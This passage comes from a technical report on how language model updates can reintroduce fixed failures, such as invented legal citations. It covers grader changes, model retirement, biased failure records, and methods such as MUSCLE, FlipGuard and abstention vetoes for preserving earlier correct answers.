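*PAPER2LLM++* (Pu, Zhao and Yin, 2026) describes a system that guards against that second cause. The system reads research papers about language model failures and checks whether the current model still has each failure. If it does, the system trains the model on newly written examples, then sets aside up to 50 of the original test questions as a permanent check. It never trains on these questions. It reruns them at each later update and rejects the update if it damages earlier fixes too much. With two small models, 24 of 30 papers led to improvements on questions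 kept out of training.

This is close to a failure record built into training, but the questions come from public benchmarks, so the models may have seen some of them in pretraining. Pu and colleagues also update the same model repeatedly, so they don't test whether a fix survives a change of base model.

### When the grader changes

A new grader can make a failure look fixed, or make it seem to have come back, even though the model's answers are the same. Huo and colleagues found that their test program had been including meaningless zeros when it averaged V-JEPA 2's scores. Correcting this moved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but changed the classification of 11 of the 506 pairs. The scoring change that raised accuracy to 51.1% altered the classification of 214 pairs, of which 114 got worse and 100 got better. The video model was the same throughout.

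These were only two changes to one model's test, and Huo and colleagues designed their comparison after seeing the changes. But their advice applies equally to language models. They recommend giving the test program its own version number and treating any change to it like a change to the model.

Developers change their graders too. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on the safety of models released that August, OpenAI warns that its graders and test data change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the scores with those in older documents. For its GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI had changed how it implemented a medical test and recalculated the older models' scores.

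When the matching rule for *Tarrow* changes, the tester should recalculate the results by applying the new rule to every answer from versions A, B and C. This is possible only if the tester has kept those answers. If version B's result changes, the difference comes from the grader.

### When an old model is no longer available

A tester can't ask version B another 50 questions after its provider has withdrawn it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) compared eight models through a commercial service in May and June 2026, and by mid-August the service had withdrawn four of them. These were open models, so people could presumably still run copies elsewhere, but a different service may use different settings.

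Users of closed models have no such alternative. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched biomedical abstracts for the language models researchers had used and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common. In about 42% of these, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lasted 16 months, and a third of the papers that mention it were published after its retirement.

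The developer should collect enough answers while each version is still available, ideally at least 50 per high-severity entry, and do a final run when the provider announces a retirement date. Sarkar was able to repeat most of his analyses because he had saved 293 raw outputs. Stored answers can't show how a retired model would have responded to a new paraphrase of a question. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open models with archived weights where long-term comparison matters most.

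### When a limit cuts off the answer

Reasoning models may use thousands of tokens before they begin their final answer. Sarkar tried 11 models with a limit of 1,500 tokens, and eight ran out before producing a usable result. All eight succeeded with a limit of 8,000. One of them also took 78 seconds, longer than his program's default limit of 60. He had earlier concluded that DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models were inaccessible, but withdrew that conclusion because his own time limit was the more likely cause of the failures.

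A cut-off answer looks like a successful fix because it names no case. The tester should record why each answer ended, mark cut-off answers as incomplete, and rerun them with a higher limit. The main run should still use the same reasoning effort and limits as the product, because these settings can affect whether the model abstains. For example, OpenAI ran its safety tests of the August models at their lowest reasoning settings to reflect how the models are mostly used.

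### Why a list of old failures flatters the new model

Suppose versions A and C are tested on the same 1,000 questions. Each gives false answers to 100 of them, including 40 that both get wrong. If the record contains only A's failures, A fails all 100 entries and C fails 40. C seems to give 60% fewer false answers, although the two versions are equally unreliable. A record of only C's failures would make A look better by the same amount.

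The comparison with version B is biased the other way, making version C look worse, because the questions were chosen from those B passed and the developer may also have adjusted B until it passed them.

This problem affects tests that developers build from users' complaints. OpenAI has a set of ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged factual errors, and it has used such cases to compare several releases.

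| New model | Compared with | False claims | Responses with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 33% less likely | 18% less likely |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | about 23% less likely | 3% less likely |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. For the second row, OpenAI says GPT-5.5's claims are 23% more likely to be correct, which presumably means 23% fewer errors per claim. The share of responses with an error barely fell because GPT-5.5 makes more claims in each response. A failure record should therefore count both false claims and responses that contain at least one.

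For the August 2026 update, OpenAI used two more sets of prompts, one of typical fact-heavy conversations and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checked the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Selection alone is unlikely to explain this, because OpenAI didn't choose the fact-heavy conversations for their past errors, and the error rate fell about as much on them as on the flagged conversations.

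OpenAI says that none of these figures represent ordinary use. They also don't show whether a new model repeats the particular claim a user flagged, though OpenAI could presumably check this for at least some of the conversations. A model that improves on flagged errors may still answer when it should abstain. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 on *AA-Omniscience*, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

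To reduce the bias, a developer can record failures from every version, including the new one, and note which version each came from. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer still needs a random sample of ordinary questions, chosen without looking at how any version answered them.

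## What can be done when a fix is lost

When a failure record shows that version C names *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping* again, the remedy depends on who controls the model. The developer can train version C further. A law firm that uses a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, can only choose between versions and change the prompt, search step or filter.

The developer could train version C on the abstention examples that fixed version B. But further training may make other answers wrong, so researchers have looked for ways to update a model while preserving the answers its predecessor got right.

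### Holding a new model to the old one's correct answers

This work began with image classifiers. Ordinary distillation trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, mistakes included. Yan and colleagues wanted the new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right, an aim they called positive-congruent training. Their method, focal distillation, adds a term to the usual training loss:

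loss = classification loss + Σ [α + β × (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)] × distance between the two models' outputs

The weight α applies to every training image, and β adds weight to the images that the old model classified correctly. Setting β to zero gives ordinary distillation.

For the two copies of a small image classifier described earlier, focal distillation cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the new copy's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving extra weight to the images that the old network had classified correctly, without imitating its outputs, reduced flips only to 5.72%, and made them more common on a second set of photographs. Averaging several networks for both the old and the new version cut flips to 1.70%, but increased the size of each version from 12 million to 187 million parameters.

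Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language tasks. They started by requiring that the new model have no negative flips, but training can't use that requirement directly because a flip either happens or doesn't, and so gives no gradient. Instead, they penalised the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, which is a form of distillation, and did so only on examples that the new model was currently flipping. Across seven classification tasks, the penalty reduced flips by an average of 30.6% when they retrained BERT, an early language model, and by 36.3% when they moved to its larger version. Average accuracy also rose, but on two tasks the retrained BERT had slightly more flips with the penalty than without it.

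Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended this to models that write text. Companies often adapt a general model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and have to train a new adapter when the general model changes. MUSCLE trains the new adapter a second time, with this loss for each token:

loss = m × KL(old, adapted) + (1 − m) × KL(new, adapted)

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the model being trained predicts the wrong token, m is 1 and training moves its probabilities towards the old model's. Otherwise m is 0 and training moves them towards those of the ordinary new model.

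| Upgrade and test | Accuracy, without → with MUSCLE | Negative flips, without → with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → 2, sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 72.9% → 79.5% | 10.3% → 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2, sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 78.0% → 77.9% | 3.1% → 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.2% → 50.7% | 5.9% → 4.2% |
| Phi 1 → 1.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 30.0% → 27.0% | 2.0% → 2.0% |

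The first row shows the largest reduction in flips, about 40%. Roughly half of it comes from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors also has fewer flips. Flips fell from 52% to 41% of the number expected by chance, according to the relative rate described earlier, which adjusts for accuracy. In the last row, the old model, Phi 1, solved only 3.4% of the problems, and training its successor to imitate it lowered accuracy without preventing flips.

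The method also requires both versions to divide text into the same tokens. Echterhoff and colleagues did not try it on upgrades that change the vocabulary, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

### A constraint on preference training

A fix can also disappear during preference training, when the developer rewards the kind of answer that people prefer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, added a penalty that applies only when this training seems to be making an answer worse:

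loss = preference loss + γ × (1 if the answer got worse, otherwise 0) × distance from the starting model

The penalty for doing worse than the starting model was tested with two training methods. In PPO, a reward model scores the answers, and the penalty applies when an answer scores lower than the starting model's answer by more than a small margin. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the penalty applies when the model has become less likely than the starting model to write the preferred one.

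FlipGuard reduced the share of answers that GPT-4 Turbo judged worse than the starting model's in all eight combinations of dataset and training method, by between 2 and 26 percentage points. It also limited some side effects. DPO alone cut accuracy on school mathematics from 39.9% to 5.5%, while DPO with FlipGuard cut it only to 24.7%. A constant penalty did almost as well on that test, at 24.0%, so making the penalty conditional added little there. However, reasoning scores on a conversation test fell with FlipGuard, and on one dataset the share of answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to the starting model's fell from 50.0% to 44.1%.

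Whether FlipGuard would protect the lawyer's fix depends on the reward model. Suppose the starting model names *Tarrow* and training has just taught it to abstain. If the reward model scores a full answer above "I know of no such decision", the abstention counts as a regression and the penalty pushes the model back towards *Tarrow*. This is plausible, because Zhu and colleagues' example of a regression is a model that has become too ready to refuse. A developer would need to check how the reward model scores abstentions before using FlipGuard.

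### Adding abstention without losing correct answers

A developer can also leave version C's weights alone and decide afterwards when to replace its answer with an abstention. Zhang (2026) did this in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* with a small image-and-text model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about pictures. Each question offered "none of the above", which was the right choice when the correct option was missing, the options did not fit the question, or the picture did not match the question.

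Zhang's method, ReFrain, uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the scores the model gives to every possible first token of its answer. The probe uses these scores to calculate how answerable the question looks. If the result is below a threshold, the software replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". This can discard a correct answer, but it can't swap one option for another.

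The threshold depends on how many correct answers the developer is willing to lose. With 1,000 answerable questions set aside for calibration, a limit of 0.5% allows five losses. The developer sorts the model's correct answers by answerability score and sets the threshold so that the veto removes only the lowest five. Changing the limit requires a new threshold but no retraining.

Zhang compared this with two ways of training the same model to abstain, on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions. One of them, EmbLoRA, also gives the model a signal of how well the picture matches the text.

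| | Correct abstentions | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, unchanged | 54.6% | – | – |
| Veto, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, 0.5% budget | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Same probe, usual 50% threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Training with EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Plain training on abstentions | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

EmbLoRA lost 62 correct answers but corrected 41 others, so its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 percentage points. The veto with a 0.5% budget lost far fewer correct answers and abstained correctly more often. Plain training abstained correctly even more often, but it lost many more correct answers.

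That drawback was smaller on a separate set of science diagrams. The 0.5% veto kept all 836 answers the model had got right and abstained correctly on 66.1% of the unanswerable questions. Plain training abstained correctly on 71.0%, lost 4 correct answers and corrected 5 errors, so a developer might well prefer it for these diagrams. The actual loss can also exceed the budget, as it did on the main test, where a budget of 1% led to a loss of 1.24%.

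A new model needs a new probe and threshold, because the probe uses the model's own scores. Even fine-tuning one model lowered the zero-loss veto's correct abstentions from 67.9% to 61.9%. The lawyer's request is also harder than the test questions, because it looks like any other legal question. The developer could still use the idea of a budget by calibrating on questions about real decisions, like the controls in the failure record, and deciding how many correct citations to give up to stop the invented ones.

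### What the law firm can do

The quickest remedy for a user is to stay with version B, which keeps the fix intact. But the user then goes without whatever version C does better, such as naming real decisions on carriers, which only C can do. This option also lasts only until the provider withdraws version B.

The firm can instead use version C and rebuild the fix outside the model. It can easily add an instruction to abstain when unsure, though version C may not follow it as version B would have. A safer option is to have ordinary software look up every cited case in a legal database and remove any it can't find. This check works whichever model wrote the citation and lets the firm keep version C's improvements, but it can't catch real cases that are irrelevant.

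If both versions are available, the firm can send only the risky requests to version B. For known failures, a rule is enough, such as sending requests about refunds for late delivery to B. Such a rule can't cover failures nobody has found yet, so the firm would need some way to predict them.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

Sheng and Lu looked for measurements that could identify negative flips when a request arrives. They studied five upgrades within model families: Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2. All these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. They treated Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case because the new model is much stronger.

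Their starting point was the new model's confidence. For multiple choice this is the probability of the chosen option, and for longer answers it is the average log-probability of the tokens. They then tested whether other signals improved the prediction. Some use one model, such as the gap between its two best options or how widely it spreads its attention over the question. Others compare the versions:

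- Likelihood drift measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. (A variant uses the old model's answer.)
- Token divergence compares all the probable next tokens at each step of an answer.
- Representation drift measures how far the model's internal state has moved. It needs versions with internal states of the same size, which only three of the five upgrades had.

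They scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ranges below cover the five upgrades.

| Test | Share of the old model's right answers that flipped | AUROC of the new model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 25–29% | 0.82–0.85 |
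| GPQA (graduate science) | 29–47% | 0.65–0.74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3–24% | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5–55% | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | 0.42–0.80 |
| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | 0.62–0.79 |

Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and on GSM8K the other signals added little. Likelihood drift and token divergence helped more on the programming tests and on MATH, where the gains were clear for three of the five upgrades. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that a multiple-choice answer depends on a single choice, while a program written fluently and with high confidence can still fail because of an error anywhere in it. No signal was best for every upgrade, and combining several rarely beat the best one.

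The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, but often little better than chance on programming. In the boundary case, however, flips on MMLU-Pro tended to be questions on which Llama 2 had been more confident than usual.

These scores cover only questions that the old model answered correctly, and a user doesn't know in advance which those are. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence then also flags questions that the old model got wrong, where switching back to the old model doesn't help. Directly comparing the two models' option probabilities did better, at 0.67 to 0.77.

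Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model in three cases. The last column shows how accuracy changed, compared with always using the new model, when they chose those questions using a signal that compares the two versions.

| Upgrade and test | Flips repaired, choosing by the new model's confidence | Flips repaired, comparing versions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
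| Qwen2 → 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 |

Random choice would repair about 10%. Only the last case gave a clear net gain, and it was small. The 29.4% is five of 17 flips, and the 1.8 points is about three more correct answers on a test of 164 problems. In the other two cases, going back lost at least as many correct answers as it repaired. Sheng and Lu also chose each signal after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose beforehand would probably do worse.

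The law firm couldn't use this method because it requires access to the models' internal states and token probabilities, which is why Sheng and Lu used open models. They also turned off Qwen3's explicit reasoning, so the results may not apply when the upgrade is to a reasoning model.

A cruder check compares only the answers from versions B and C. If version C names a case and version B abstains, a person should look the case up. Running both versions doubles the cost of each request, and the check will also flag real decisions that only version C has learned. Sheng and Lu did not test this check.

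### Compatibility against improvement

Yan and colleagues point out that copying the old model would eliminate negative flips but bring no improvement. Avoiding flips doesn't always lower accuracy, since average accuracy rose with Xie and colleagues' method and accuracy rose in most of MUSCLE's tests. But Zhang's veto never corrects a wrong answer to an answerable question, and the fallback discards some of the new model's correct answers.

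Imitating the old model can also preserve its errors. Focal distillation imitates the old model's wrong answers, with less weight, whenever α is above zero. MUSCLE imitates the old model wherever the new one is wrong, even if both are wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues defend this by arguing that users learn to cope with familiar mistakes, so a model that can't be right should at least be consistent. The argument has some force even for confabulations, since a familiar one is easier to filter out than a new one. But it is a poor reason to train a model to repeat a falsehood when it could abstain. Echterhoff and colleagues also name the transfer of old biases as a risk they did not examine.

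Whether the lawyer's fix survives depends largely on which predecessor the developer trains version C to match. Matching version A would teach C *Tarrow*. Matching version B would preserve the abstention, but only if the training counts abstaining as correct. It could also make C abstain on real decisions it has since learned. The developer could limit this by having C imitate B's abstentions only on requests where a person has confirmed that no such decision exists.

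None of these studies tested whether a method keeps a fixed confabulation from returning. Positive-congruent training, its language version, MUSCLE, and Sheng and Lu's fallback all dealt with general performance in tasks such as classification, mathematics, summarising and programming. Zhu and colleagues came somewhat closer by including TruthfulQA, where FlipGuard raised the score from 63.9% to 66.5% with DPO but only from 51.5% to 51.9% with PPO. Zhang measured abstention directly, but on multiple-choice questions, where the model could pick a wrong option but not make up a name.
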